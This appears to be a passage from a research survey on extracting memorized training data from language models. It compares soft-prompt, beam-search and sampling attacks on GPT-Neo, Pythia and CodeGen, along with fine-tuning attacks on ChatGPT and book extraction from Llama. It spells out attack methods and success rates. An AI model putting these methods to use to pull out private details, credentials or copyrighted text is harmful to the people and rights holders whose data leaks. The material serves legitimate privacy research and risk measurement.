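About 110 of the 133 extra suffixes came from choosing the correct suffix more often when it was among the candidates. The soft prompt made the correct suffix easier to distinguish from the other candidates, so even ranking by perplexity usually picked it. Calibrated confidence can't explain this gain, because it raised top-guess accuracy by only half a percentage point.

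### More correct guesses, the same contest score

Yu and colleagues recovered 136 more correct suffixes with a beam search of width two than with baseline sampling, but the contest score stayed near 320. Averaging over context lengths recovered 32 fewer correct suffixes than the beam search, but 26 more counted toward the score.

Since the score stayed flat, beam search must have moved some of the remaining wrong guesses up the list, ahead of correct ones, as well as correcting others. If it had only corrected 136 guesses and left the rest as they were, no correction could have lowered the score. Each would have added a correct guess before scoring stopped, removed an error and let scoring continue further down the list, or made no difference.

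Al Sahili and colleagues found the same trade-off across six decoding methods. As accuracy rose from one method to the next, likelihood got worse at separating correct guesses from wrong ones. The least accurate method, sampling with a repetition penalty, gave 450 correct guesses and an AUROC of 88.4% for this separation. The most accurate, which used automatically tuned settings, gave 508 correct guesses and an AUROC of 82.6%.

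The two effects almost cancel for a cautious attacker. An attacker who accepts 5% of the wrong guesses keeps about 195 correct suffixes with the repetition penalty and 189 with the tuned settings, each with about 25 errors. The attacker can't tell which guesses in the list are the 58 extra correct ones.

Finding more correct suffixes helps little unless the attacker can also tell which guesses are correct. The Delft entry had slightly fewer correct guesses than the beam search of Yu and colleagues but scored 85 suffixes higher.

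### Did soft prompts reach new suffixes?

The Delft entry, which used no soft prompt, and *Ethicist*, which used one, had nearly the same candidate recall. The soft prompt therefore seems mainly to raise the probability of suffixes that GPT-Neo could already produce.

Other results fit this explanation. In *Ethicist*, the correct suffix ranked first for 63% of prefixes, ranked in the top three for 68%, and appeared among the candidates for 69%. The correct suffix ranked first in about nine of ten cases where GPT-Neo produced it, compared with three in four in the Delft entry. Later attacks with more elaborate prompts had the correct suffix as their top guess for about 65% of prefixes, still below the 66.9% for which the Delft team generated it without any prompt.

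But similar totals don't prove that the attacks found the same suffixes, since sets of 669 and 690 out of 1,000 could share as few as 359. The Delft candidates were also probably more random, so candidate recall with the *Ethicist* settings and no prompt might have been well below 669. If so, the prompt added many suffixes that the *Ethicist* decoder would have missed without it, even if a more random decoder could have found them.

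The evidence supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. A direct test would be to draw 100 samples for the same prefixes with the same decoder, once with the prompt and once without, and count the suffixes that appear only with the prompt.

### How longer context changes the result

When *Ethicist* shortened the prefix from 50 tokens to as few as 10, top-guess accuracy fell roughly linearly for all three methods tested, and the full attack's contest score changed fastest.

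Yang and colleagues instead added the tokens that come before the prefix in the Pile. The table gives the share of suffixes that their CoSPED attack recovered exactly with a short and with a long soft prompt.

| Real text before the suffix | Soft prompt of 20 vectors | Soft prompt of 100 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 55.7% | 64.5% |
| 100 tokens | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 150 tokens | 94.8% | 95.1% |

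The longer soft prompt raised recovery by 8.8 points with 50 tokens of real text, but by only 0.3 with 150. Ozdayi and colleagues also found that their soft prompt helped less as the prefix grew. A soft prompt therefore seems to make up for some of the missing context, but real text works much better, since another 50 tokens of it raised recovery by 16 to 24 points.

These figures also help clarify how the organizers selected the passages. According to the Delft paper, GPT-Neo had completed every suffix by greedy decoding from the last 100 tokens. If so, plain greedy decoding from 100 tokens would succeed on all of them, and a soft prompt trained to improve extraction would have to cause about a fifth of the completions to fail. GPT-Neo much more likely received up to 150 tokens during selection. Small differences in software, or the soft prompt itself, could account for the last 5%.

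### Most wrong guesses go wrong early

Exact recovery becomes harder as the suffix gets longer, but not at a constant rate. In *Ethicist*, accuracy fell more and more slowly as the suffix grew from 1 to 50 tokens, and the soft prompt slowed the fall further. Yang and colleagues report how many CoSPED guesses were still entirely correct after 5, 10, 25, 40 and 50 tokens. From these figures one can work out where the guesses first went wrong:

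| Part of the suffix | Still correct at the end of it | First error here, per 1,000 guesses | Chance of an error at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–5 | 85.2% | 148 | 3.2% |
| Tokens 6–10 | 78.2% | 70 | 1.7% |
| Tokens 11–25 | 70.5% | 77 | 0.7% |
| Tokens 26–40 | 66.6% | 39 | 0.4% |
| Tokens 41–50 | 63.9% | 27 | 0.4% |

The last column covers only guesses that were correct up to that point. Of the 361 failures, 218 (60%) began in the first ten tokens. If errors were equally likely at every token, about 96% of guesses would have been correct after five tokens, instead of 85%.

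Extraction fails more because guesses start on the wrong passage than because small uncertainties add up over the 50-token suffix. Once a guess has the first ten tokens right, those tokens serve as extra context, and the rest of the guess is usually correct too. Giving the model more of the real text before the suffix mostly solves the problem. With 150 tokens of preceding text, 98.6% of guesses had the first ten tokens right, compared with 78.2% with 50.

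An attacker could therefore try many different openings for the suffix and let GPT-Neo complete each one, instead of sampling 100 whole suffixes that often begin the same way. Beam search does this to some extent, which may be one reason it finds so many correct suffixes.

### Larger models give up more, and more recognizably

*Ethicist* tested four models trained on the Pile, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with every increase in size, and the full attack beat the simpler ones on all four. Al Sahili and colleagues give figures for the same models without a soft prompt:

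| Model | Top-guess accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 19.8% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 50.8% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 58.7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 70.6% |

That is about 30 points for each tenfold increase in size, compared with 19 in the 2022 memorization study. Some of the difference is probably because the organizers chose passages that GPT-Neo 1.3B had memorized, and the smallest model may not have memorized many of them.

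Ordinary sampling recovered more suffixes from GPT-J than any published soft-prompt attack has recovered from GPT-Neo 1.3B. This result is more surprising because nobody chose the passages to suit GPT-J.

A larger model also improves the contest score, which better decoding often fails to do. Yu and colleagues combined averaging over context lengths with the high-confidence reward. Their top-guess accuracy was 46.8% on the 1.3B model and 54.8% on the 2.7B model, a gain of 80 correct guesses. The contest score, converted from their figures, rose from 34.4% to 44.1%, with 96 more correct suffixes before the 100th error. Beam search had produced 136 more correct guesses on the smaller model without improving the contest score. The larger model probably helps because it has memorized passages more firmly and gives them a higher probability, which makes correct guesses easier to generate and to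 recognize.

### Why did three in ten suffixes never appear?

About 310 suffixes in 1,000 never appeared among the samples in *Ethicist*, and 331 never appeared in the Delft entry. A complete lack of memorization can't be the usual reason, because GPT-Neo produces nearly all of these suffixes from a longer context. (In some passages the longer context may just make the suffix easier to guess, for example by showing the pattern of a list.)

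Some suffixes may be missing because 100 samples are too few, but taking more would probably still miss most of them. A suffix with a 3% chance of appearing in each sample has only a 5% chance of being absent from all 100, so most of the missing suffixes must be rarer than that. In the Delft team's small test, going from ten candidates to a hundred raised candidate recall from 58% to 69%. If most of the suffixes missing after ten candidates had had a chance of around 1% per sample, the increase would have found more than half of them. In *Ethicist*, accuracy also rose quickly up to ten samples and only slowly after that.

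The decoder may also have made some suffixes impossible to generate by excluding an unlikely token they contain. Hayes and colleagues give an example from a larger model, Pythia 12B, in which greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix but failed at the 37th, where the correct token ranked second. If the decoder had chosen that token, every later correct token would have ranked first. Top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40 produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time. Some of the benchmark's missing suffixes may be like this, but nobody has counted them.

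The best-supported explanation for the failed extractions is that a 50-token prefix is too weak a cue for GPT-Neo 1.3B. This explains why longer context helps so much and why many errors occur in the first few tokens. It also fits the failures that Yu and colleagues show, in which the model switches to the wording of another licence. The prefix does identify the suffix in principle, and GPT-J makes better use of it.

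GPT-Neo often repeated the same wrong continuation across samples, as one would expect if it confused similar passages. In *Ethicist*, wrong guesses came up about 30 times in 100 on average. *Leak It* (2026) reports more scattered guesses for one document it tested on Pythia-2.8B, where all 24 samples were different and none was close to the true text. For a second document, the 24 samples contained only six distinct continuations, including the true text.

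These explanations overlap, because a weak cue lowers the probability of the correct tokens and the decoder may then cut them off. The remaining question is how low the probabilities are. Hayes and colleagues provide a way to find out without drawing any samples. A researcher gives the model the prefix and the true suffix together, reads off the probability of each suffix token, and multiplies them. If *p* is the resulting chance of producing the suffix in one attempt, the number of attempts needed to see it at least once with probability *g* is

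$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-g)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With *p* = 0.001 and *g* = 0.9, this comes to about 2,300 attempts. Hayes and colleagues checked the method by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages from the Pile, and the predicted and observed chances matched. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies the same measure to books.

At the Delft team's speed, 24 hours would be enough for 2,400 samples per prefix. That gives a natural way to sort the missing suffixes:

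- If *p* is above about 1 in 1,000, plain sampling would probably find the suffix within the contest's time limit on similar hardware.
- If *p* is lower because of one or two unlikely tokens, the attacker needs a search that tries alternatives at those positions.
- If many tokens are unlikely, the prefix has not brought up the passage, and changing the decoder will hardly help. The attacker has to change the input, for instance with a better soft prompt.

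Repeating the calculation with a trained soft prompt would also show whether the prompt typically makes reachable suffixes more likely (raising *p* from 5% to 60%, say) or makes new ones reachable (raising *p* from one in a million to 10%). The experiment requires only GPT-Neo and the training examples, whose suffixes are public, so it can be run without the unreleased test set or a copy of the Pile.

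## Whether the results carry over to other text, models and measures

GPT-Neo 1.3B is a small model from 2021, and the organizers chose passages it could already complete. Later studies tested other models on the same passages, built a similar test for code, gave attackers more freedom, and measured extraction in other ways.

### The same passages on other models

For their 2024 paper, Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested several families of models on the contest's 1,000 validation passages. For each passage, a model received the 50-token prefix and made one guess by greedy decoding. Besides GPT-Neo and GPT-2, they tested EleutherAI's Pythia models and Salesforce's CodeGen-NL, the first stage in a series of code models. Pythia and CodeGen-NL were both trained on the Pile.

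| Model | Parameters | Suffixes recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 1.8% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 45.6% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 49.7% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 56.3% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 56.8% |
| CodeGen-NL | 2.8 billion | 57.5% |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 72.8% |
| CodeGen-NL | 16 billion | 77.9% |

There is no sign that choosing the passages with GPT-Neo 1.3B favored that model. Pythia 1.4B recovered slightly more, and the three models with 2.7 to 2.8 billion parameters came within 1.2 points of one another. Any large enough model trained on the Pile seems to memorize these passages, so the contest's results are not specific to GPT-Neo 1.3B. They do depend on the training data, since GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, recovered only 1.8%.

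EleutherAI also trained Pythia models on a version of the Pile without duplicate files, but this hardly reduced extraction. The largest model tested still recovered 71.8% of the suffixes. This doesn't show that the passages were unique to begin with, because removing duplicate files leaves a licence in place wherever it opens a different program, as Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out. EleutherAI also trained these models for about one and a half passes over the smaller dataset, so they saw part of it twice. The result still weakens the earlier evidence from OPT, whose lower accuracy on the passages probably had more to do with the sources Meta left out than with the removal of duplicates.

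Further training on other material had a much larger effect. Salesforce continued training CodeGen-NL on code in several programming languages to produce CodeGen-Multi, then on Python alone to produce CodeGen-Mono. The table shows how many of the contest's suffixes each model recovered.

| Model size | After the Pile | After mixed code | After Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 29.5% | 24.8% | 14.9% |
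| 2 billion | 57.5% | 31.0% | 20.2% |
| 6 billion | 70.8% | 41.4% | 17.5% |
| 16 billion | 77.9% | 35.1% | 22.3% |

Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that a model's earlier training data stays vulnerable, especially in larger models. The largest model recovered the most at the end, but the two largest also lost the highest proportions of what they had recovered before, over 70% each. The lost suffixes may still be in the weights, because one greedy guess from 50 tokens is a weak test.

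### A similar test for code

The Delft team also built a benchmark of Python code. They took files with at least five copies on GitHub, cut a random run of 150 tokens from each, and gave CodeGen-2B-Mono the first 100. They kept the passage if the model produced the last 50, the suffix, exactly. The test has 1,000 such passages, and the attacker sees only the 50 tokens before the suffix, as in the contest.

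CodeGen-16B-Mono recovered 47.1% of the suffixes by greedy decoding. (The paper's text once gives 38% for the largest model, but that is the figure for the 6-billion-parameter version.) The smaller Mono models recovered 38.2%, 30.3% and 10.1%, so larger models recover more for code too. As in the contest, these percentages cover only passages that a model had already completed from a longer context, so 47% is not an estimate of how much GitHub code the model has memorized.

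The team concludes that code models memorize at a lower rate than text models. The evidence is thin, because the two sets of passages were selected differently. The team also did not check that each prefix had only one continuation, so a model could reproduce real training code and still fail. They mention this as a possible reason for the gap. Using CodeGen-2B-Mono to select passages may also favor the Mono models over the others, which were trained on less Python.

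A comparison within the code benchmark is more reliable. The team sorted the passages by hand and found 135 that consisted mainly of data, such as dictionaries and lists of values. The largest Mono model recovered 69% of these and 44% of the 679 passages of ordinary program logic. For the smallest, the figures were 38% and 6%. The contest reports a single rate for all its text, which can hide large differences between kinds of content. Memorizing data passages is also worrying because files like these can contain credentials. The team found names, email addresses and some API keys among the memorized passages, though the keys were already easy to find with a search engine.

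### Attackers with several prompts and models

Contest entrants had one prefix per passage and one model. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) argues that real attackers have more to work with. They can rephrase or shorten a prompt as often as they like, and they can query several versions of a model, because companies release models in different sizes and update them regularly. An attacker who recovers passages A, B and C in one attempt and A, B and D in another has recovered four passages in total.

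They tested this mainly on Pythia, using 100,000 passages drawn uniformly from its training data, and counted a passage as extracted if any attempt reproduced its 50-token suffix:

- Varying the prompt recovered over 20% more than a single prompt. Some suffixes came out only with a shorter prompt, although longer prompts worked better on average.
- Using several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, raised the extraction rate by up to a factor of 1.5.
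- Combining two kinds of variation, such as prompt length and model size, gave two to three times the rate of the basic attack.

The same approach worked on personal details. The best single attack recovered 22.2% of 2,000 items from the Pile, such as names and contact information, and combining checkpoints raised this to 33.1%. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered extraction rates, but combined attacks still extracted more than single ones.

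These results limit what we can infer from the contest about how much training data an attacker could extract. An entrant could have shortened the prefix, and Yu and colleagues did something similar when they averaged predictions over several context lengths. But the rules barred entrants from using other models trained on the Pile, which ruled out most of the gain.

More and colleagues also assume that the attacker can check each answer against the true text, so their rates are most comparable to the contest's candidate recall. An attacker who can't check the answers would still have to rank them, and they don't test how well that would work.

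Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern on the contest's own 15,000 training passages. They computed the probability of each suffix after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens of prefix. The probability was highest at 20, 30 or 40 tokens for about a third of the passages, and it was lower after 50 tokens than after 10 for 4.3%. A longer prefix therefore helps on average, but not for every passage.

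Their evidence has two weaknesses, though. They treated the whole Pile as OPT's training data, but Meta had trained OPT on only some of the Pile's sources. They also compared only which probability was higher, so a change from one tiny probability to another can count even though no attacker would notice it.

### Production chatbots

GPT-Neo continues whatever text it receives. A commercial chatbot is trained further to answer questions and refuse some requests, which makes it less likely to recite its training data. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, tested whether this training prevents extraction. The paper is a later version of the ChatGPT study that recovered ten thousand examples for about $200.

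They used two kinds of attack. One pushed ChatGPT out of its usual conversational behavior, and OpenAI has since blocked it. The other gave the model a little extra training that restored its tendency to continue text. The table shows the share of 1,000 outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from a 9-terabyte collection of public text. Each prompt was five tokens from Wikipedia.

| Model | Unmodified | Extra training on text from the Pile | Extra training on text extracted earlier |
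|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.3% | 10.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 11.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion parameters | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

The researchers excluded matches with the text used for the extra training. Chat training had therefore hidden much of the memorized text without removing it. The same may be true of the Pile passages that CodeGen stopped producing after its training on code.

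Those rates are for untargeted extraction, but the team also ran a targeted test much like the contest's. They gave GPT-3.5 the beginning of a document and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. With extra training, it did so for about 4% of excerpts from published books. For passages that an earlier attack had already extracted from the model, the rate was over 75%, even though those prompts averaged 84 tokens, compared with 315 for the books. The gap shows how much the choice of passages affects the success rate on a commercial model. The contest's scores resemble the 75%, and an attacker who wants a particular book should expect a rate nearer 4%. The rate for books in the training data could be higher, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the tested books the model had seen.

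These experiments show that targeted extraction can work on closed chat models as well as on open models that only continue text. They used versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and early 2024, so the percentages don't describe current products.

### Measuring the chance of extraction

The contest counts exact matches, and only those near enough to the top of a list. Hayes and colleagues instead ask how likely an attacker is to obtain a suffix at least once in a given number of attempts. If each sample succeeds with probability *p*, the chance after *n* samples is again

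$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A passage counts as extractable if this chance reaches a level that the researcher chooses. In their Pythia 12B example, where greedy decoding fails at a single token, *p* is 16.2% with random sampling. The chance of seeing the suffix is then

$$1-(1-0.162)^6\approx 65\%$$

after six samples, and 14 samples are enough to make it 90%. The table gives the chances for some other values of *p*.

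| Probability in one sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 16.2% | 83% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

This measure does not penalize wrong guesses. A contest entrant who draws 100 samples for the Pythia passage will almost certainly have the right suffix among them, but scores only by selecting it and placing it high enough in the list. Hayes and colleagues argue that wrong guesses often matter little, because an attacker can check a phone number or a credit card number by other means. If so, their measure describes the risk better than the contest score does. For a private letter or an unpublished contract, there may be nothing to check against, and the attacker then has to pick out the right guess without outside help, as contest entrants did.

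The choice of measure can change which model appears more vulnerable to extraction. On 10,000 Enron emails, greedy decoding recovered more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B. But when Hayes and colleagues held the required probability of success and the number of samples equal for both models, GPT-Neo always had the higher extraction rate. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared models only by greedy decoding, so the small differences in their results might also reverse under another measure.

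The measured risk also depends on how many samples the attacker can draw. For Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding recovered 1.3% of the emails, and the figure rose to 9.0% with unlimited samples. But an attacker who has to be 99.9% sure of success needs more than 169 samples per email just to match the greedy rate.

Tiwari and Suh confirmed the effect of repeated sampling on several datasets, including the contest's. Greedy decoding was best for a single attempt, but most random methods recovered more after about 3 to 20 samples per passage. With 30 samples, the usual one-attempt rate understated extraction by a factor of up to 2.14. The contest-era advice to make decoding less random therefore suits an attacker who must commit to one answer, but an attacker who can check many answers benefits from more variety.

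With enough samples, a model might also produce a suffix it had never seen. Hayes and colleagues tested this on emails from outside the training data. Even when they required only a 10% chance of success, Pythia 2.8B produced almost none of these emails until the number of samples passed 50,000. An exact match within a realistic number of attempts is therefore strong evidence of memorization.

This approach measures how much a model has memorized better than the single greedy guess does, and it takes no more computation, because a researcher who knows the suffix can compute *p* without drawing any samples. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* adopts it for models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. The prefix-and-suffix format suits such models less well. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) calls the format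 a natural choice for models that predict each token from those before it, whereas a diffusion model can also fill a gap in the middle of a text.

The new measure hasn't replaced the contest as a test of attacks, since computing it requires already having the text an attacker is trying to find. In December 2025, Al Sahili and colleagues still described the contest's data as the only recognized benchmark for targeted extraction they knew of.

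### Near matches and whole books

Requiring an exact match also misses some memorization. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* counts a suffix as extractable if one sample has at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it with no more than five token edits. This gives the 2.57% rate mentioned earlier for OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, over four times the 0.61% that greedy decoding reproduces exactly.

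In tests on *The Great Gatsby* with Llama 2 70B, the looser criterion added 1,606 passages. For 1,289 of them, the sampling method could never have produced the exact text. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash. The contest would have counted every one of these as an error, so its scores probably underestimate how much usable text can be extracted. Near matches help less with short secrets. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and Tiwari and Suh found that allowing one or two wrong tokens made most four-token names no easier to extract under top-*k* sampling.

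An average over many passages, such as a contest score, can also be a poor guide to how much of a particular document a model has memorized. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 200 books on 14 models, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes and the same 0.1% threshold. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time to find which parts a model had memorized. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the Books3 collection, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel in the same collection, less than 0.4% of the text was extractable from any model.

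The book study confirms that context matters. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the extractable share rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. But some passages in other books could not be extracted at any prefix length tested. The contest's selection rule excluded most such passages.

In the study's control experiments, the researchers tested Llama on books published after its training and could extract almost nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations, which also appear in many other places. Similarly, a correct completion of a licence or publisher's notice in the contest shows that GPT-Neo memorized the wording, but doesn't show which document it came from.

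The researchers extracted a nearly exact copy of the 304-page Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B after giving it only the first few words. The model continued the text by beam search, 50 tokens at a time. Apart from chapter headings, which their program inserted, every later prompt consisted of text that the model had generated. The copy's similarity to the book was 0.992, where 1 is identical. They describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested. It does show that an attacker doesn't always need 50 known tokens before every suffix, as the contest required, because a model that has memorized a long text thoroughly enough can generate the next prefix itself.
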